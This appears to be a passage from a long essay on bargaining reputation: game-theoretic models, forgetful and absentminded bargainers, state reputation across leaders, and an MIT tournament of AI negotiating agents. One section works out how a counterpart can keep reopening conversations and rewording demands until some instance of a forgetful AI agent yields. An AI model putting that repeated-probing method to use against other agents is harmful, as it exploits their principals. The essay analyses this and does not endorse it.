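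A buyer who really is stubborn does no better, with an expected gain of $1,999.80. A 10% suspicion was worth 34 to the incumbent in the chain store, but here the two suspicions cancel out.

They don't cancel if one side is more reasonable. Suppose the seller's firm price is $8,000 instead of $10,000. The buyer now gains $4,000 by giving in, so she loses more with each minute she waits, and she will wait only if the seller gives in at 3% a minute. She needs to give in at only 1.5% a minute to keep him waiting. Because ordinary sellers give in faster, a seller who holds out would prove himself stubborn in 77 minutes, while the buyer would need 154. She has to close that gap by giving in immediately with a probability of 68%. The seller expects about $4,700, more than twice what he expected when he asked for $10,000, and the buyer expects $4,000.

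Abreu and Gul show that if the players can imitate many different stubborn demands, and the suspicion of stubbornness is tiny, delay almost disappears. Two equally patient hagglers would then agree on about $7,000 straight away. The large loss in the carpet example therefore depends on giving each side only one stubborn demand to imitate.

People behave somewhat like this. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced. Field data fit the model less well. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare report that studies of union contracts and eBay offers find plenty of delay but more compromise than the model predicts. In strikes, one side rarely concedes completely, but in the model, anyone who offers a compromise reveals that they are ordinary and soon has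 to accept the other side's full demand.

### A buyer who loses track of time

Schlegel and Sun now give the buyer their amnesia pill, and the seller sees her take it. The buyer still knows both prices and the rules, but she no longer knows how long the haggling has lasted. At any moment she can tell only that nobody has given in yet.

After three hours of the seller's show of firmness, a buyer with a normal memory would have been fairly sure that he was stubborn, but a buyer who can't tell three minutes from three hours can't reach that conclusion. Her opinion of him never changes, so her behaviour doesn't either, and he cannot wear her down. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, she keeps offering $4,000, and the seller realises that she always will. He gives in without delay, and she gains $8,000.

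An AI buyer could be in this position without a pill if its owner's software started a new instance for every message and showed it only the seller's latest price. Most systems resend the whole conversation, so this setup would usually be a deliberate choice. An instance that could read the dates on earlier messages would not be forgetful in this sense.

The argument has some gaps. A bargainer can behave the same way at every moment without being firm. If the buyer expects the seller never to move, she should pay $10,000 at once, with or without a memory. If the seller expects her to do that, he is right not to move.

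In Schlegel and Sun's equilibrium, an ordinary seller gives in immediately, so the buyer can also infer that a seller who is still haggling is probably stubborn. Holding out forever against a stubborn seller earns her nothing, while giving in would earn her $2,000. But she can't tell the first moment from the third hour, so if she always gave in, she would do so in the first moment, before an ordinary seller had the chance to.

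Her best response is to give in slowly, at a fixed rate. Schlegel and Sun do not work this out, but it follows from their numbers. Suppose the seller knows that he is facing an ordinary buyer who has lost track of time. At least three outcomes are then equilibria:

| An ordinary seller gives in | The buyer gives in | Buyer expects | Seller expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 45 seconds on average | at 1% a minute | $7,060 | $2,000 |
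| after 84 minutes on average | at 1% a minute | $2,040 | $2,000 |
| never | at once | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The outcome in the top row is close to the one Schlegel and Sun describe. The buyer would too often surrender to a seller who was about to give in himself if she gave in faster than 1% a minute, and would waste time on stubborn sellers if she gave in more slowly. But the seller expects $2,000 whether he chooses 45 seconds or 84 minutes, so he has no particular reason to prefer the shorter time, and forgetting makes a very good result for the buyer possible but not certain.

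It is also unclear why she would take the pill. In Schlegel and Sun's equilibrium, the seller also gives in to a buyer who refuses the pill, because he assumes she is stubborn. An ordinary buyer could therefore refuse it, get the same price, and still notice if the seller turned out to be stubborn. This is less of a problem for an AI agent that forgets because its owner built it that way. But the seller would have to know how the owner built it, and proving that might require special hardware.

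### Ultimatums that don't work

Forgetting can help a bargainer in a different way when there is a deadline. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) studies a negotiation that lasts a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a proposer offers one of two deals, and a respondent accepts or refuses. The two sides prefer different deals, but both get nothing if they have not agreed by the end of the last round. The proposer remembers everything, while the absentminded respondent sees each offer but does not know which round it is in.

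The glove negotiation fits this model if the supplier can offer only $5.00 or $4.40 a box. Suppose the talks last three days, neither side minds waiting, and the gloves cost the supplier $3.80 a box. The hospital group would otherwise pay $5.20 a box elsewhere, so on 10,000 boxes it gains $2,000 from a deal at $5.00 and $8,000 from one at $4.40. The supplier makes $12,000 at the higher price and $6,000 at the lower one.

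A buyer that can count the days has no bargaining power here. On the last day it will accept $5.00, since $2,000 is better than nothing. The supplier knows this and never offers anything else, so the buyer might as well accept on the first day.

Wittbrodt finds three kinds of equilibrium when the buyer is absentminded and both sides are patient enough. Forgetting makes no difference in one of them, where the supplier always offers $5.00 and the buyer accepts.

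In another, the supplier offers $4.40 on the first day because the buyer would refuse $5.00. Refusing makes sense only if the buyer expects a better offer to follow, and that depends on which day it thinks it is when an unexpected $5.00 offer arrives. The buyer can reasonably guess that it is the first day. It would have accepted $4.40, so the talks could reach a second day only if the supplier had already made an unexpected offer on the first.

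In the remaining equilibrium, which interests Wittbrodt most, both sides act partly at random. The buyer accepts $5.00 half the time. The supplier offers $5.00 on the first two days. On the third day it is indifferent between offering $5.00, which gives it a 50% chance of $12,000, and conceding to $4.40, which gives it a certain $6,000. It holds at $5.00 with 80% probability and concedes with 20%.

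These odds also leave the buyer indifferent between accepting and refusing. Accepting $5.00 is worth $2,000. Refusing is worth $2,200 on average if it is the first day, $2,400 if it is the second and nothing if it is the third. The talks reach the second day half as often as the first, and reach a third day with an offer of $5.00 one fifth as often as the first. Weighting the three values by 1, 0.5 and 0.2 gives an average value for refusing of exactly $2,000.

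An absentminded player, such as a forgetful buyer, often does best by deciding at random. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a player earns 10 by continuing twice and then stopping, 1 by continuing three times and nothing by stopping earlier. A player that can't tell the stages apart earns 1 by always continuing and nothing by always stopping, but it earns 1.83 on average if it continues with a probability of 74% each time.

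Wittbrodt also proves that the absentminded buyer behaves exactly like one that chooses a single rule in advance and applies it in every round. A bargainer can therefore behave this way without forgetting anything. A union's bargaining committee may know the date but have a mandate that lists the proposals it can accept and makes no exception for the last night. The same is true of a glove buyer with an instruction that takes no account of the deadline.

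This explains why ultimatums lose their force. "Take it or leave it, today is the last day" only works on a buyer that would change its answer on the last day. A supplier that knows the buyer will give the same answer every day may improve its offer to avoid losing the deal.

The equivalence is limited, however. In Wittbrodt's comparison, the buyer chooses the best rule given what it expects the supplier to do, but does not announce the rule first. A buyer that could publicly bind itself to refuse $5.00 would get $4.40 on the first day and gain $8,000, while an absentminded buyer may end up with $2,000.

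### What the refusals cost

In the equilibrium that involves chance, the glove negotiation ends like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| $5.00 on the first day | 50% |
| $5.00 on the second day | 25% |
| $5.00 on the third day | 10% |
| $4.40 on the third day | 5% |
| No deal | 10% |

The buyer's average gain is $2,100, only $100 more than if it had kept track of the days. The supplier's average falls from $12,000 to $10,500. Forgetting hurts the supplier far more than it helps the buyer, and most of the difference is lost in failed deals.

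With ten days instead of three, fewer than one negotiation in a thousand fails, but the buyer's advantage shrinks to 18 cents. The buyer still refuses the first offer half the time, however long the talks can last. Wittbrodt shows that the chance of refusal depends only on how much the supplier would lose by giving way. Patience makes failure more likely, because a patient buyer has less to lose by refusing, so the supplier has to give way less often on the last day to keep the buyer indifferent.

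The buyer's power also depends on the supplier having only two offers to choose from. Suppose instead that the supplier can name any price and that both sides mind waiting, even slightly. If the buyer expects $4.40 tomorrow, it will pay a little more to settle today, so the supplier can ask for a little more. The same reasoning applies to each new price, up to $5.20. In Wittbrodt's version with two rounds and a freely divisible surplus, the proposer takes the whole surplus immediately. Delay returns only if neither side minds waiting.

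This limits how far the result applies to AI agents, which mostly bargain over prices that can change by as little as a cent. It applies better to a choice between two contracts, or to a buyer authorized to pay only certain prices.

The outcome also depends on which side forgets. If the supplier is absentminded and the buyer knows the date, a deal can still be delayed, but it never fails, because the buyer always accepts on the last day. If both are absentminded, as two simple AI agents might be, the same three kinds of equilibrium return.

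### A counterpart that can try again

The forgetful rug buyer and the absentminded glove buyer both benefit because the other side loses something when they refuse. The rug seller loses money with every minute, and the glove supplier loses the whole deal if the third day passes. An AI agent may face a counterpart that loses almost nothing from a refusal. If the supplier can open new conversations at will and the buyer's agent cannot recognise it, the supplier can keep asking for $5.00 until some instance of the agent accepts.

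None of the papers on forgetful bargainers makes the following calculation, but it is simple. If an agent yields with probability *q* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it yields at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

An agent with a *q* = 0.1 chance of yielding on each attempt has a 65% chance of yielding at least once in *n* = 10 attempts, and a 90% chance in 22. An agent that yields only one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of yielding at least once in 100 attempts. Wittbrodt's buyer, which accepts $5.00 half the time, would almost certainly accept it within ten.

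Randomising is sensible against a supplier with three chances but disastrous against one with unlimited chances. The supplier earns $6,000 more at $5.00 than at $4.40, so if *q* is 0.1, each attempt is worth up to $600. An automated message costs far less than that. Even if *q* were 0.001, each attempt would be worth up to $6.

The attempts may not be independent. An agent that always gives the same reply to the same message will refuse the tenth identical request if it refused the first. But the supplier can change the wording, and once it finds a version that works, it can reuse that version every week. The danger could therefore be greater or smaller than the formula's estimate. The formula also applies in reverse, since the hospital group could repeatedly send its agent back to a forgetful supplier.

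A buyer's agent with a record of past attempts could notice that the same supplier had already asked nine times. Without that record, the agent is fully protected only if *q* is zero, meaning that no argument can move its limit. A rule that yields slowly, like the rug buyer's 1% a minute, works only if the seller loses something with each minute that passes.

### One reputation in several negotiations

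Being recognised also has a drawback. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), by Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, extends Abreu and Gul's model to one central player who negotiates with two others at the same time. All three players see every concession. The central player is either stubborn in both negotiations or ordinary in both.

Suppose a dealer is selling two rugs. For each rug, the demands and the $10,000 to divide are the same as before. Anna, who wants one of the rugs, is stubborn with a probability of 40%. Ben, who wants the other, is stubborn with a probability of 10%. The dealer is stubborn with a probability of 20%.

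If the two negotiations are completely separate, the party with the weaker reputation in each one gives in immediately half the time. The dealer's reputation is weaker than Anna's but stronger than Ben's, so the dealer expects $2,000 from Anna and $5,000 from Ben, for a total of $7,000.

If both buyers can see everything, the dealer expects only $4,000. As soon as he gives in to one of them, both know that he is ordinary, so he has to give in to the other as well. Anna, who has the strongest reputation, can wait, so the dealer risks two sales by holding out but can win only one concession, from Ben. He will hold out only if Ben gives in at twice the normal rate. That makes Ben's silence more convincing, so his reputation catches up faster. Ben no longer has to give in at the start, and the dealer loses the extra $3,000 that came from Ben's immediate surrender.

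Anna's expected gain also falls, from $5,000 to about $2,800, because the dealer no longer gives in to her immediately half the time. Ben's stays at $2,000. If Anna's reputation were stronger still, the dealer would sometimes have to give in to both buyers at the start, and Ben would gain.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that sharing a reputation in this way never helps the central player, and hurts him only if one of the other players has the strongest reputation of the three. The loss remains even when all the suspicions become tiny, as long as their ratios stay the same. If the dealer negotiates with Anna first and Ben afterwards, rather than with both at once, sharing a reputation can hurt him even when all three start with equal reputations.

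The paper's examples are governments that owe money to several groups of creditors and firms that bargain with several unions. An AI agent that runs hundreds of supplier negotiations under one company's name is in a similar position. The proofs cover only two counterparts, but a simulation with three gave similar results.

A principal could try to avoid this problem by using agents that nobody can connect with one another. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's benchmark of two separate negotiations, which describes that situation well, the dealer earns $3,000 more. But the separation would have to be thorough. In a variant where Ben learns that Anna and the dealer have reached a deal but not who gave in, the dealer can do even worse than under full visibility. News of the deal makes him look weaker because a stubborn dealer would have been less likely to reach one.

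The benchmark also assumes that each buyer still sees a 20% chance that the dealer is stubborn. If he sells through anonymous accounts, the buyers can only go by what they know about anonymous accounts in general. If they therefore put the chance at 10% or less, he expects $2,000 from each buyer, or $4,000 in total, and gains nothing by selling anonymously.

A dealer with a strong reputation has more to lose from anonymity. If buyers thought he had a 40% chance of being stubborn, the same as Anna, he would expect $8,500 whether or not they could see each other's negotiations. If he used anonymous accounts and buyers put that chance at 10%, he would expect $4,000.

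## States that change leaders: who owns the reputation

A dealer who sells his own rugs is both the principal and the negotiator. A state bargains through presidents and ministers, and the country lives with the results after they leave office. States are the best-studied human case of a lasting principal with replaceable negotiators. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a state's past firmness changes how others treat it, and more recently about whether any such effect outlasts the leader who stood firm.

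### Does backing down invite a challenge?

President Truman justified fighting in Korea in 1950 by saying that doing nothing "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for this view. He held that a state's commitments are linked, so a retreat in one region encourages challenges in others.

Later scholars looked for this in the historical record and found little sign of it. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in more marginal regions. Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that people attribute an opponent's welcome behaviour, such as a retreat, to circumstances that may not recur, and unwelcome behaviour, such as a refusal to back down, to character. On this account an opponent can earn a reputation for resolve but hardly ever one for weakness,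 so a government has little to fear from giving way. Daryl Press went further in 2005. He studied German leaders in the 1930s and American officials in the Cold War, and concluded that they judged threats by the other side's present power and interests, regardless of what it had done in earlier crises.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that the critics had overlooked how reputation affects judgments about a state's interests. Governments can't observe each other's interests directly, so they infer them partly from past conduct, much as the entrants do in the chain store game. An official who says that a rival doesn't care enough about some islands to fight for them may be relying on the rival's reputation without mentioning it.

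Once a crisis has begun, leaders mostly discuss new information, such as troop movements. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain would not use force because it had always negotiated over its colonies since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. A scholar who read only the records of the crisis would find no direct trace of this reasoning. Britain did fight, which shows that a reputation can shape a rival's decision without correctly predicting what the state will do.

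Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each year they paired every possible challenger with every possible target and checked whether the challenger had started a dispute. A country that had given way without using force got a score of 1 the following year, and the score then fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero. They controlled for distance, alliances, democracy, military capabilities and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

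| What the target did in the previous year | Its chance of a new challenge, compared with a country that had not done so for ten years |
|---|---|
| Gave way without using force | More than twice as high |
| Gave way, leaving out the opponent it gave way to | About 60% higher |
| Gave way over territory, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| Used force and won | About a third lower |

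The 60% figure is the best evidence for reputation in Schelling's sense, because it concerns countries that had only watched. The territorial figure may partly reflect old disputes resuming. A retreat on some other issue had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. The evidence that winning helps a country is weaker than the evidence that giving way hurts it, since the benefit of winning disappears if the analysis doesn't account for how often a country gets into disputes.

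Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist, objected in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that these figures link the outcome of one dispute to the start of another, but don't measure what anyone thought about the state's resolve. She also argued that some states may just be good at winning. The objection has some force because Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for how unequal each pair of countries was, but not for which of the two was stronger. Weak countries that often give way and often face challenges could therefore produce part of the pattern. The effect remained when they compared each pair only with itself at other times, which makes lasting weakness an unlikely explanation. A temporary decline could still have caused both the retreat and the next challenge.

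Pfundstein Chamberlain also found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behaviour. Most of the threats it has made since the end of the Cold War have still failed. Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and resisted anyway. She explains this by separating the willingness to start a fight from the willingness to accept its losses and to inflict violence. Weak states believed that America would attack but doubted that it would endure a long war. A glove supplier might likewise be sure that the hospital group will walk out of talks and will return within days, when stocks run low. A useful record of resolve would therefore include how long the buyer stayed away.

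Another bias works in the opposite direction. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, point out that states avoid backing down when it would badly damage their reputation. The retreats that occur are therefore likely to be the less damaging ones, so studies of them tend to understate what a reputation is worth.

### The country or its leader

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, examined 42 prominent works on reputation and found that 69% treated it as belonging to the country and 21% to the leader. They theorize that reputation attaches to whoever has the most influence over the decision.

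This result comes from a two-round chain-store game in which the government consists of a leader and a group of elites. Suppose the leader and the elites each have a 10% chance of being the type that always resists. If the elites make the decisions, the government is like the chain store's single incumbent, and changing the leader does not affect its reputation. If the leader decides and then leaves office, the next leader has a 10% chance of resisting whatever happened before, because nobody has learned anything about the newcomer. The departing leader also had no reason to resist for the sake of reputation.

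To test the theory, Renshon and colleagues asked 1,804 Americans to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in two earlier crises, whether its current leader had been in office then, and whether that leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

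Past firmness raised the estimated chance that A would stand firm from 35% to 80%. Most of this effect remained after a change of leader. Keeping the same leader added 16 percentage points to the effect if the leader had very little control, and 24 if the leader had complete control. In a second experiment, 3,177 people read a detailed account of a confrontation between the United States and Iran. Past firmness raised their estimates from 32% to 66%, and keeping the same leader added 5 or 11 points, depending on the leader's control.

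The sizes of these effects are not a good guide to real crises, because participants learned the country's record and the leader's powers from a sentence or two, whereas a foreign ministry has to work them out. But the pattern held in both experiments. Past firmness raised estimates of A's resolve by 28 points even when a leader with complete control had since left office, although the simple model predicts no effect in that case. Participants may have expected the new leader to resemble the old one. Renshon and colleagues note that separate reputations for each leader may disappear if successive leaders have nearly identical preferences.

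Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found that a country that had given way faced about the same added risk of a challenge whether or not the leader responsible was still in power. This doesn't contradict the experiments, since a leader effect as small as the one in the Iran scenario could easily go undetected in their historical data.

### Khrushchev's view of two presidents

In the experiments Lupton reports in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), a state's past conduct affected what participants expected of a new leader, but the leader's own words and actions mattered more. First impressions tended to last.

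Lupton also used translated Soviet documents to trace what Nikita Khrushchev thought of two American presidents, and she discusses her findings with three reviewers in *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023). Dwight Eisenhower soon earned a reputation for resolve, but his successor, John F. Kennedy, did not inherit it. Kennedy repeatedly promised to defend Berlin without following up, and he wavered during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Khrushchev thought him weak until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

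Khrushchev's opinion of Eisenhower supports the idea that reputations attach to the people who influence decisions. At a summit in Geneva, Khrushchev thought Eisenhower was deferring to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, so he paid more attention to Dulles's resolve. Similarly, a supplier who believes an AI agent is only passing on a purchasing manager's decisions has reason to study the manager.

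Kathleen Powers, one of the reviewers, suggests that Khrushchev may have noticed mainly what confirmed his existing opinions. She adds that the case studies can't establish whether American resolve made him back down. The experiments have a related weakness, because participants chose which information to open, and by the third stage only 45% opened anything about the leader's behaviour.

Brian Blankenship asks whether a leader who threatens and then retreats loses a reputation for resolve or for honesty. In Lupton's experiments, leaders who backed down after tough talk still seemed more resolute than those who backed down after weak talk, so bluffing carried no obvious extra penalty. Lupton replies that the same behaviour can damage both reputations, but that Khrushchev judged Kennedy's resolve separately from his credibility.

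Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives a reason why firmness may be easier to demonstrate than good intentions. A weak state may cooperate only because it lacks the power to do anything else, so others can infer little from its cooperation about how it will behave once it is strong. But if it stands firm even while weak, it will be even more willing to fight when it is stronger. Findings about how well records of cooperation work may therefore be a poor guide to records of resolve.

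### The turnover trap

A new leader's resolve is hard to judge. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models a state whose successive leaders may differ in resolve. Other states can't observe that resolve, and how a leader bargains affects how likely that leader is to lose office. Amanda Licht, who later worked with Wolford, explains the trap in Binghamton University's *Turnover test*. A foreign rival will risk a conflict to find out whether a new leader is weak, because it could gain so much if the leader is. New leaders have so much to lose by looking weak that they act more aggressively than experienced leaders with the same resolve. Together, these behaviors make war more likely even though neither side wants one.

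Entrants in the chain store never return, so they have no reason to probe like this. A supplier that sells gloves every week does. Suppose the hospital group switches to a new AI model, and the supplier thinks there is a chance *q* that the new agent will pay $5.00 a box when pressed. The supplier's weekly profit is again $12,000 at $5.00, $6,000 at $4.40 and nothing after a walkout. If the agent's first response reveals how it will always respond, and the supplier expects to sell for *n* weeks, then holding out in the first week pays when

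*q* > 1 / (*n* + 1).

For a single sale, testing the agent is worthwhile to the seller only if the chance that it yields is better than even. Over nine weeks, any chance above 10% is enough. If each change of model raises fresh doubt, it invites another test. Each test that ends in a walkout costs the hospital group $8,000 compared with buying at $4.40.

The historical evidence broadly fits the trap. Wu and Wolford found that disputes were especially likely to escalate to force after a change of leader or political institutions, and that this risk then fell over time if the states could expect further disputes. *Same as the Old Boss?* (Wu, Licht and Wolford, 2021), a study of rival states from 1918 to 2007, narrowed this finding. The risk fell over a leader's time in office only for democratic leaders from outside their predecessor's coalition and for autocrats who had inherited their predecessor's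 coalition, such as Bashar al-Assad, who took over Syria from his father in 2000.

Licht argues that rivals can already predict how a democratic successor from the same party will behave, and that an autocrat who seized power by force may not last long enough to be worth testing. The trap arises only when rivals are unsure about a new leader and expect that leader to stay in power.

Early conflict may have other causes. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026) uses evidence from ancient China and emphasizes the constraints new leaders face at home. To the extent that this is right, conflict after a change of leader is weaker evidence of reputation-building. Such conflict would also be a poor guide to AI agents, which have no domestic opponents.

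### When a new agent is like a new leader

A new agent resembles a new leader only if it has some discretion. If the hospital group sets a limit of $4.40 and its agent always obeys, replacing the agent is like replacing an ambassador who reads out written demands, so the supplier should judge the hospital group rather than the agent.

The chain-store example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chain appoints a new manager after every five towns. Each manager decides alone whether to fight, cares only about those five towns, and has a separate 10% chance of being stubborn. By the thresholds worked out earlier, rivals stay out of each manager's first two towns, and an ordinary manager's expected earnings from the other three are zero. Over twenty towns, four ordinary managers would expect to earn a total of 16, while a single ordinary incumbent would expect to earn 34. If each manager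 ran only three towns, ordinary managers would expect to earn nothing.

Now suppose the chain secretly orders every manager to fight every rival. If the rivals understand that the chain decides, and initially see a 10% chance that it always fights, a change of manager doesn't matter and the chain can expect 33.25. If they wrongly think that each manager decides alone, their estimate goes back to 10% whenever a new manager is appointed, and the chain earns only 13 from the same order.

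Renshon and colleagues similarly limit their theory to cases where observers can tell how much influence a leader has. The glove supplier usually can't tell, so it has to guess whether an instruction or the model's own habits caused a walkout. In Anthropic's trial market, instructions to bargain hard had little measurable effect, which suggests that habits matter, although a fixed price limit leaves less room for them. Suppliers may also overestimate the agent's influence, since participants in Renshon and colleagues' experiments attached some reputation even to leaders with very little control.

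### Successors that are copies

Unlike Eisenhower and Kennedy, last week's glove buyer and next week's may be nearly identical. If the model and the instructions stay the same, a new instance is close to the extreme case that Renshon and colleagues describe, in which successive leaders have almost identical preferences. The turnover trap then largely disappears, because the supplier can apply what it learned last week and has little new to discover. Some uncertainty remains, since a model can respond differently to the same offer on different occasions.

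Successive leaders of a country usually get what they have in common from that country, for example from its parties and schools, but copies of an AI model get it largely from the developer, which sells the same model to other buyers. A supplier that got another hospital's agent to pay $5.00 might expect the same from a hospital group's agent running the same model, even though the group had no part in that concession. The supplier would then be drawing lessons about one principal from what another principal's agent did, whereas Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's bystanders drew lessons about a country from what that country did to others.

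The closer equivalent of a new president is a new model or a new set of instructions. Elections and coups are public, but a company can change its agent's model without telling anyone. A supplier that doesn't notice the change will rely on an outdated record and won't test the new agent. One that only suspects a change may test an agent that hasn't changed. To preserve its reputation through a change of model, the hospital group could keep the same price limit and tell suppliers that the group itself sets it. The new agent would then be more like a democratic successor from the same party, whom rivals have less reason to test.

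New leaders also have a personal reason to look tough, because looking weak could hurt them for the rest of their time in office. An AI instance has no such reason of its own, so the hospital group would have to tell each new agent to hold out when a supplier tests it.

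## The MIT negotiation competition: what firmness earns in one-off deals

In February 2025, MIT researchers held a tournament in which AI agents bargained with one another over used furniture, a lease and a job contract. The agents had no track record and no future deals to protect, so the results show how much firmness helps when reputation plays no part.

### How the competition worked

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people for the tournament described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. About 31% of them reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Each entrant wrote a prompt (a set of instructions for an AI model) and could test it on the sale of a used lamp. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers added the facts of each case and told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that differences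 in behaviour would come from the entrants' prompts.

In the first round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two rounds totaled 180,098 negotiations.

The seller of the chair could return it to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120. A sale therefore gave them $80 to divide, and each scored zero if they failed to agree. The contracts covered several issues, so the two sides could gain by trading concessions. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 without a deal.

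Each pair of finalists met six times, swapping roles in each of the three scenarios, but neither agent could know this because every negotiation started afresh and agents never saw their opponents' nicknames. Past conduct did predict present conduct, since the same prompt produced similar results over hundreds of negotiations, but this was the only one of the four conditions for a reputation that held. Counterparts had no record to consult and no name to link a record to, and an agent could not improve a later deal by walking out of an earlier one.

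The scoring also gave entrants a reason to avoid stubborn agents. It rewarded agents for their own gain and the joint gain, but also for leaving the counterpart with a good opinion of the negotiation and for using few messages.

### What warmth and dominance earned

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on both warmth and dominance. They defined warmth as friendliness and empathy, and dominance as being assertive, firm or forceful and pressing one's own interests. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with the model.

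They then estimated how an agent's results varied with its two scores. For the chair, the estimate was

gain in dollars = 19.21 + 0.06 × warmth + 0.06 × dominance,

with failed negotiations counted as zero. The table shows what their estimates imply for a prompt that scores 50 points higher on one of the two scales. "Unclear" means that the effect could easily be chance.

| Outcome | Chair: warmth | Chair: dominance | Lease: warmth | Lease: dominance |
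|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | up about 10 percentage points | unclear | up about 11 percentage points | unclear |
| Own gain, all negotiations | +$3 | +$3 | +226 points | unclear |
| Own gain, deals only | unclear | +$4 | −90 points | unclear |
| Joint gain, all negotiations | always $80 if they agree | always $80 if they agree | +522 points | unclear |
| Counterpart's rating | +0.25 | unclear | about +0.5 | unclear |

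Warm agents did better because they reached more deals. Within the deals they made, they got no more than cold agents did for the chair, and less for the lease. Their better ratings have the same origin. Among chair negotiations that ended in a deal, 50 points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by only 0.01. (The counterparts doing the rating were AI agents too. In separate data, an AI model's ratings of negotiations had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the people who had taken part.)

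Dominant agents got slightly more from the chair deals, $4 out of $80, and about 28 extra points from employment deals worth about 2,100 to each side. Dominance had no clear effect on gains from the table or lease deals. The paper's general statement that dominant agents claimed more value once they had a deal therefore rests on two of the four scenarios.

Coldness reduced the chance of a deal, but dominance by itself had no clear effect on it in any of the four scenarios. This qualifies the finding in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to end up without a deal. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that an agent named "Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, was good both at reaching deals and at claiming value. Counterparts routinely walked away from "The Art of the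 Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth.

Entrants seem to have expected otherwise. After receiving their first-round results, the 157 who competed in both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant on average for the final.

The warmth and dominance scores together account for only about 0.2% of the variation in gains between individual chair negotiations. Warmth and dominance were not assigned at random, so a prompt with a high dominance score may also have contained better advice about preparation.

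### A forceful manner and a firm limit

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price it will accept. The dominance score rates the language and tactics in the prompt and doesn't measure this price, so an agent may sound forceful and then give way.

A firm reservation price shows resolve only when it is stricter than the negotiator's alternative. The store sells the chair for $120, so a buyer who refuses to pay $125 saves $5 by going there. Refusing to pay $110 takes resolve, because the buyer then pays $10 more at the store. The hospital group showed the same resolve when it turned down gloves at $5.00 and bought them at $5.20.

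The published transcripts show that how forceful an agent sounds can differ widely from how firmly it holds its price. As a seller, The Art of the Deal asked $150, came down to $140 and called an offer of $120 "laughable". The buyer left, so the agent lost the $80 it would have gained by taking $120 rather than the store's $40. An agent named "Loser", instructed only to be the worst negotiator possible, scored 0 for dominance. It asked $200, never lowered its price and also lost its sale. Of the two, Loser behaved more like the stubborn type in the bargaining models.

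In another negotiation, a buyer named "The Arctic Diplomat 2.0" offered $80 and politely repeated the figure until the seller, "Mr. Nice Guy", had come down from $100 in three steps. The exchange doesn't show whether the buyer had a firm limit, since it might have paid $85 if the seller had held out for one more message.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured firmness from the offers themselves. They compared people with four language models by fitting an S-shaped curve to each series of offers. Their measures include the timing of concessions and a Concession-Rigidity Index, which captures how rigid the offers are. People adjusted to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and aimed for fixed points, whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. More capable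 models adapted no better.

If that holds generally, a supplier can learn little about a buyer's position from how firmly the buyer's agent negotiates. The supplier may still learn how the model tends to bargain, which could help it predict later negotiations with any buyer that uses the same model.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how extreme an agent's opening offer was and how much the agent conceded, on average, with each later offer. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. The agent either worked alone from written preferences or could consult a user, played by another AI model. Agents that could consult a user made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. They also made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and their payouts were 13.7% higher.

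That gain depended on what the user told them. It vanished when the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user gave a full briefing at the start and only stock phrases after that, about half of the gain returned. This fits Anthropic's trial market, where a specific price had more effect than an instruction to bargain hard.

Small concessions are only indirect evidence of resolve, because an agent can concede slowly and have no limit. A more direct measure would be how often an agent walks away from an offer that beats its alternative. Vaccaro and colleagues have promised to release their transcripts, so a researcher could count how many sellers walked away from an offer above $40.

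### What a walkout buys when nothing follows

A one-off negotiation is like the last market in the chain-store game, where an ordinary player has no reason to fight. When The Art of the Deal let a $120 buyer go, it gave up $80 for a reputation that no later buyer would hear about.

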